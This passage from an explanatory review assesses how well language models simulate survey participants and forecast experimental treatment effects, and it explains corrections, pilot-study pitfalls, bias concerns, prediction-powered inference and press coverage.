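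Some of that accuracy is due to the effects being small. Simply predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% lower than this forecast's and 47% lower than that of always predicting zero. These gains are substantial, and the model almost certainly hadn't seen the results, but questions from the same paper are related and 21 papers is a small sample. The papers also had unusually detailed plans, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast.

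Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider. This partly addresses Hewitt's concern that users cannot tell which of GPT-4's predictions to trust. However, the models forecast results directly, so the finding doesn't show that the spread of answers in a silicon sample measures uncertainty accurately.

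In another behavioural test, Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* analyses the Upworthy Research Archive, which contains thousands of experiments on alternative news headlines. The company's researchers asked GPT-4o-mini what share of readers would click on each headline, and its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the human treatment effect. Spotify regards headlines as a nearly ideal case for a language model, because the treatments are short texts and the training data includes much writing about what attracts readers. Changes to prices, layouts or algorithms would probably be harder to predict.

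### Why the results differ

As in the drinks-tax example, simulated people can be poor poll respondents and still give accurate treatment effects, because errors shared by the treatment and control groups cancel out. In the digital-twin study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, or more than 10 points on a scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 30. Peng and colleagues equate this to the error from averaging the answers of about ten people. For treatment effects, GPT-4's rescaled predictions were as informative as data from roughly 500 participants. The studies used different questions and methods, so the ratio of 500 to ten means little, but errors in average opinion can clearly be large even when errors in effects are modest.

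The errors may not cancel completely. If a model handles the treatment text differently from the control text, its errors differ between the two conditions, and subtracting one result from the other leaves some error behind. In an earlier test, twins built from the same participants' answers reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

The size of predicted effects is harder to explain, because the errors go in both directions:

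| Test | What the model did | Approximate correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments | Answered as simulated participants | Multiply by 0.56 |
| Vivalt's three newest models | Forecast effects from study plans | Multiply by 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Spotify's GPT-4o-mini test | Estimated click rates for headlines | Multiply by 2.6 |

Applying GPT-4's correction to the headline predictions would make them worse: they would recover about 22% of the effect instead of 39%. The tests differ in model, task, outcome and method of estimating the correction, so they don't show which difference matters most. A researcher would need human results from similar experiments to choose a correction, and even those may not be enough. In Spotify's analysis, a simple linear adjustment failed on experiments held back for testing, while more flexible methods succeeded.

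Homogenization could make simulated effects too large or too small. If simulated participants always gave the most common answer in their group, a message that raised real support from 47% to 52% would raise simulated support from 0% to 100%. A message that raised real support from 52% to 57% would have no simulated effect, because simulated support would already be 100%. Real silicon samples are less extreme, and averaging over varied personas smooths out some of the jumps. But Park and colleagues' results include an effect about twelve times the human size and a study in which every run gave the same answer in both conditions.

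Newer models have improved more at some kinds of prediction than at others. On the papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 29% lower than GPT-5.1's, the oldest model in Vivalt's comparison, but only 6% lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. Morris and colleagues found no such improvement when they used newer models to simulate polls. The tasks draw on different knowledge. Evidence from earlier trials can help a model forecast the effect of a cash grant, but it does not show how many people currently support a policy that pollsters have only just started asking about.

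## Replacing participants or helping to plan studies

### What the authors recommend

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and their co-authors propose using GPT-4's predictions to pilot a study before paying for it, to choose which interventions to try, and to find published results that need replication. They do not see the predictions as a replacement for human samples. For the *Nature* version, they assessed the proposed uses against their archives. They also surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw.

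They caution that their experiments took place in the US and mostly presented text, so accuracy could be lower in other countries or for treatments such as a conversation or a cash payment. They also note that the model may have undiscovered biases, and that outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4 because it is a closed model. Researchers who rely on predictions, they add, may come to favour studies that models predict easily.

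Hewitt gave more practical advice in Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025), a reprint of Miller's article. Before testing a way to change attitudes to climate policy or increase trust in vaccines, he "would definitely first simulate that experiment". Errors matter less, he said, when the model only helps to select conditions or word a question. For more ambitious uses, researchers need to know whether their study is similar enough to the studies used to validate the model, and he thought that in most cases they could not yet be confident that it was.

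A hypothetical example shows how a forecast can help in choosing interventions. A health agency has 20 vaccination messages, whose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. GPT-4's predictions correlate with those effects at 0.37, as they did in the megastudies that included expert forecasts. Any tests on people are large enough to identify the best message tested.

| How the agency chooses | Expected advantage over an average message |
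|---|---|
| Use GPT-4's first choice | 1.4 points |
| Test five random messages on people | 2.3 points |
| Test GPT-4's top five on people | 3.1 points |
| Test all 20 on people | 3.7 points |

GPT-4's shortlist recovers more than half of what the agency loses by testing only five messages. The agency would lose much more by skipping the human test. Someone could also misuse GPT-4 to rank existing anti-vaccine posts by how much harm they would do, and Ashokkumar and her coauthors asked for stronger safeguards.

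Researchers can find results that need replication by simulating published experiments and looking for findings that fail to reappear. Jessica Hullman and her co-authors suggest this in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, noting that researchers have the resources to replicate only a tiny share of the literature. A failed simulation is probably more informative than a successful one, because a model may repeat a false conclusion learned from the original paper, and some models produce significant effects even where people show none.

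### A pilot that goes wrong

A simulated pilot can mislead even a researcher who plans to test people afterwards. Suppose that answers to a question have a standard deviation of 25 points and the model predicts a treatment effect of 10 points. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called 80% power. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation / effect)² people, which comes to 98.

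If the model's prediction is exaggerated as much as GPT-4's were on average, the true effect is 5.6 points and the study needs about 313 people per group. With 98, its power is only about 35%, so the researcher will probably miss the effect and may abandon a treatment that works. An estimate has to reach about 7 points to be significant in a study of that size, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by at least a quarter.

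Simulated answers that vary too little make this worse. If the researcher also takes the standard deviation from the simulation and gets 15 instead of 25, the formula gives 35 people per group. The real study would have about a 15% chance of detecting the effect. The standard deviation should come from people, perhaps from an earlier survey that asked the same question. Rescaling the predicted effect helps too, but 0.56 is an average. If the true effect were 3 points, the study would need almost 1,100 people per group. Planning for the smallest effect worth finding is safer.

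Small human pilots also estimate effect sizes poorly. With 25 people per group and the same standard deviation, the standard error is about 7 points, compared with a typical error of 5.3 points for GPT-4's rescaled predictions, so the simulation may well give the better estimate. A human pilot is still better for finding out whether participants misread the instructions or give up halfway.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes another problem for researchers who simulate many possible studies and run only the promising ones. Most hypotheses in such a search are false, so even a modest bias in the model can fill the shortlist with false positives. Suppose 10 of 100 possible treatments work, and the model finds a significant effect for 8 of them. Suppose it also finds a significant effect for 83% of the treatments that don't work, the worst figure in the replications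 by Cui and colleagues. That adds about 75 false positives, so the shortlist has 83 treatments and about 10% of them work, the same proportion as before the screening.

Ranking treatments by predicted effect avoids this problem, but Hullman's team warn that such rankings are less precise than they appear. They cite simulations by Manning and colleagues that correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, with both errors among the smaller ones. If laboratories published their simulated rankings alongside the human results, others could judge how far to trust such predictions.

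Some uses in planning don't require accurate predictions. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the same paper, Hullman proposes having a model generate awkward but plausible data so that researchers can check whether their planned analysis would work on such data.

### Objections to simulated participants

People who want to replace participants often want to simulate groups that are hard to study. Hullman's team collect proposals to simulate elites, small minorities and people from the past, and to give simulated respondents questionnaires that would exhaust real ones. These uses are attractive, but researchers have the fewest human answers to check the model against in these cases. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues argued in their reply to Dillion's team that human participants remain indispensable in moral psychology.

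Defenders of simulation can argue that researchers need not check every new question if the model has done well on many similar ones. GPT-4's record on 70 experiments is a reason to expect useful forecasts for the next US survey experiment of the same kind, but a good record does not establish that simulated answers can replace human data. Suppose a model's estimate of support for the drinks tax is 2 points too high when the description includes the school-meals sentence and 2 points too low when it doesn't. The average error is zero, but the estimated treatment effect is 4 points too large.

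Errors of this kind can make statistical results unreliable even when a model is usually right. Hullman's team describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To use simulated answers without correction, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors do not affect the quantity under study. This would require human answers to the same questions, and a researcher with enough of those would have little need for the simulation. The objection mostly does not apply to planning, because the researcher then runs the experiment on people.

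Other critics ask which people a model resembles. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and less like those of people in countries culturally distant from the US. Crockett and Messeri, as summarized by Hullman's team, argue that unrepresentative training data and the historical conditions behind it fundamentally limit how far simulated participants can generalize. Hullman's team also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that when a model answered as a member of a demographic group, its answers were often closer to outsiders' descriptions of the group than to what its members said. In Cui's replications, the success rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

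Jacy Anthis, a visiting scholar at Stanford, is more optimistic. He told Miller that bias is tractable and that researchers can already reduce it by basing simulations on interviews or fine-tuning the model. Nicole Meister's group had some success by first showing the model how a group had answered a related question. This worked better for opinions than for preferences. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars may well distrust technology in general, but a reader who likes war books may or may not like mysteries. All these remedies use data from the people being simulated, so studies could use fewer participants but would still need some.

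Whom a model resembles also matters when researchers use it to plan studies. If a team in rural Kenya uses a model that answers like an American to choose which five of 20 messages to test on people, the test will expose any message the model wrongly favoured, but the team will miss any good message it rejected, because nobody will have tested it.

Messeri and Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding", in which useful-looking output leads them to think they understand more than they do. Bickley applies this warning to the *Nature* study, arguing that GPT-4 may predict a result by matching patterns, without any insight into its causes. This is a serious objection to using simulations to test a theory of why people change their minds, but it matters much less to someone choosing between two messages, who mainly wants to know which will work.

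Their related warning about an "illusion of exploratory breadth" also applies to planning studies. Scientists may believe they are searching every testable hypothesis when they are searching only those that suit the tool. Hullman's team expect models to be better at simulating reactions to written messages than to tone of voice or gesture, and they note that cheap online participants may already have narrowed the questions researchers ask. Ashokkumar and her co-authors share this worry. Confirming the chosen studies on people doesn't solve the problem, because the studies no one chose remain untested. A partial remedy would be to spend some of the budget for human participants on treatments picked at random, including some that the model ranked low, which would also show how often the model was wrong to reject a treatment.

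Synthetic polls raise a different problem. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A measurement must refer to something that exists now, whereas a forecast concerns a future outcome. Forecasters do not need to talk to anyone, and some predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating. A synthetic election poll can therefore be a legitimate forecast, and the vote count will later show whether it was right. No vote count can check a simulated figure for current support for a drinks tax. If a company publishes that figure as public opinion, it is presenting a predicted survey result as an actual one.

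Recht also has doubts about human polls. Pollsters cannot recruit truly random samples, so they adjust their results with models of their own, and when Pew found that simulated and human samples differed, Recht asked which was right. Still, even a flawed poll can detect a change in public opinion, which a model trained before the change cannot do unless someone gives it newer information. These objections don't apply to planning studies, where the researcher wants a forecast and the experiment will later test it. Recht calls language models "excellent" at prediction, mentioning Vivalt's results, and says the academic dispute is about measurement and interpretation.

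### Combining simulated and human answers

Statistical calibration offers a middle course, in which researchers use simulated answers in the final analysis but rely on real participants to correct them. The method that Hullman's team explain in most detail is prediction-powered inference. The researcher surveys a sample of people, has the model answer as each of them, and then has it answer as a much larger sample with the same mix of backgrounds. The estimate is:

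human average + weight × (simulated average in the large sample − simulated average for the same humans)

In an invented example, 200 people read the drinks-tax description with the school-meals sentence, 200 read it without, and the weight is 0.4.

| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 52 | 47 |
| Simulated average for the same humans | 70 | 66 |
| Simulated average in the large sample | 68 | 67 |
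| Calibrated average | 51.2 | 47.4 |

In the first column, the calculation is 52 + 0.4 × (68 − 70) = 51.2. The treatment effect is 3.8 points after calibration, compared with 5 in the human data alone. The model overstates support by almost 20 points, but the subtraction cancels that error. The remaining difference reflects who happened to be in each group. Judging by their backgrounds, the people who read the sentence were slightly keener on such taxes than the population, and those who didn't were slightly less keen.

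The researcher chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. Informative predictions from the model shrink the margin of error, and if the predictions are useless, the best weight is zero and the human result is unchanged. With a very large simulated sample, n participants give about as much precision as n / (1 − r²) participants would without the model, where r is the correlation between individual people's answers and the model's predictions for them. The digital twins tested by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.2, at which 1,000 participants would give the precision of about 1,040. Halving the number of participants needed for the same precision would require a correlation of about 0.71.

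Adding simulated responses has reduced the need for human participants only modestly. When Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues increased the effective sample size by up to 14% in two large social surveys. Better models may help, but people can answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

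GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 in the 70 survey experiments measures how well it predicted differences between treatments. Calibration depends on predicting differences between individuals, so the high correlation does not imply larger savings. A researcher could use this correlation by averaging the human result with GPT-4's rescaled forecast, but an unusually bad forecast would then bias the result, and avoiding that bias is the main advantage of calibration.

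Calibration requires the simulated people to have the same mix of backgrounds as the human sample, or the researcher must reweight them to match. The model must not have been trained on the human answers used to correct it. The human sample must also be large enough to estimate the correction reliably, but Hullman's team note that such a sample may be large enough to answer the research question without the simulations. They consider the extra work most worthwhile when precision is valuable and participants are expensive, as in research on health interventions.

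van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, apply the idea to randomized experiments. Their design has predictions for everyone in the experiment but collects answers from only some of them. They derive estimates of the average treatment effect that are unbiased even in small samples, provided the design meets stated conditions, whereas the usual guarantee for prediction-powered inference holds only when samples are large. Unbiased means right on average over many repetitions, so a single study can still miss. Their software helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and predictions. Broska recommends starting with a small pilot on both people and the model, which shows how informative the predictions are before the researcher commits to a split.

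### Coverage in the press

Stanford University's 2025 article about the working paper repeats the paper's warnings about bias, low variation and untested uses, and its point that human data remain essential. The article does not mention that the model exaggerates effect sizes, which anyone following the advice to simulate first would need to know. It also omits the risk that someone could use the model to select harmful messages.

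Bickley's article, which The Conversation published the day the *Nature* paper came out, includes both. It also limits the finding to text-based US survey experiments and mentions that accuracy differed between groups. Its main omission is the weaker performance on megastudies, which matters because Bickley recommends using forecasts to choose between versions of an intervention.

Two days later, the Austrian news agency pressetext ran *KI-Vorhersagen sind mit Vorsicht zu genießen* ("AI predictions should be treated with caution"). It attributed to the Harvard researchers the criticism that a system can predict human answers without understanding human behaviour. The wording is very close to Bickley's, so the agency probably mistook an outside commentator's view of the study for the researchers' own.

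In September, Gupta wrote in *Science News* that AI agents were not ready to replace people in behavioural research. The article was about digital twins, and Smith's Pew report that month was about opinion polls. Neither contradicts the *Nature* paper, which tested predictions of treatment effects.
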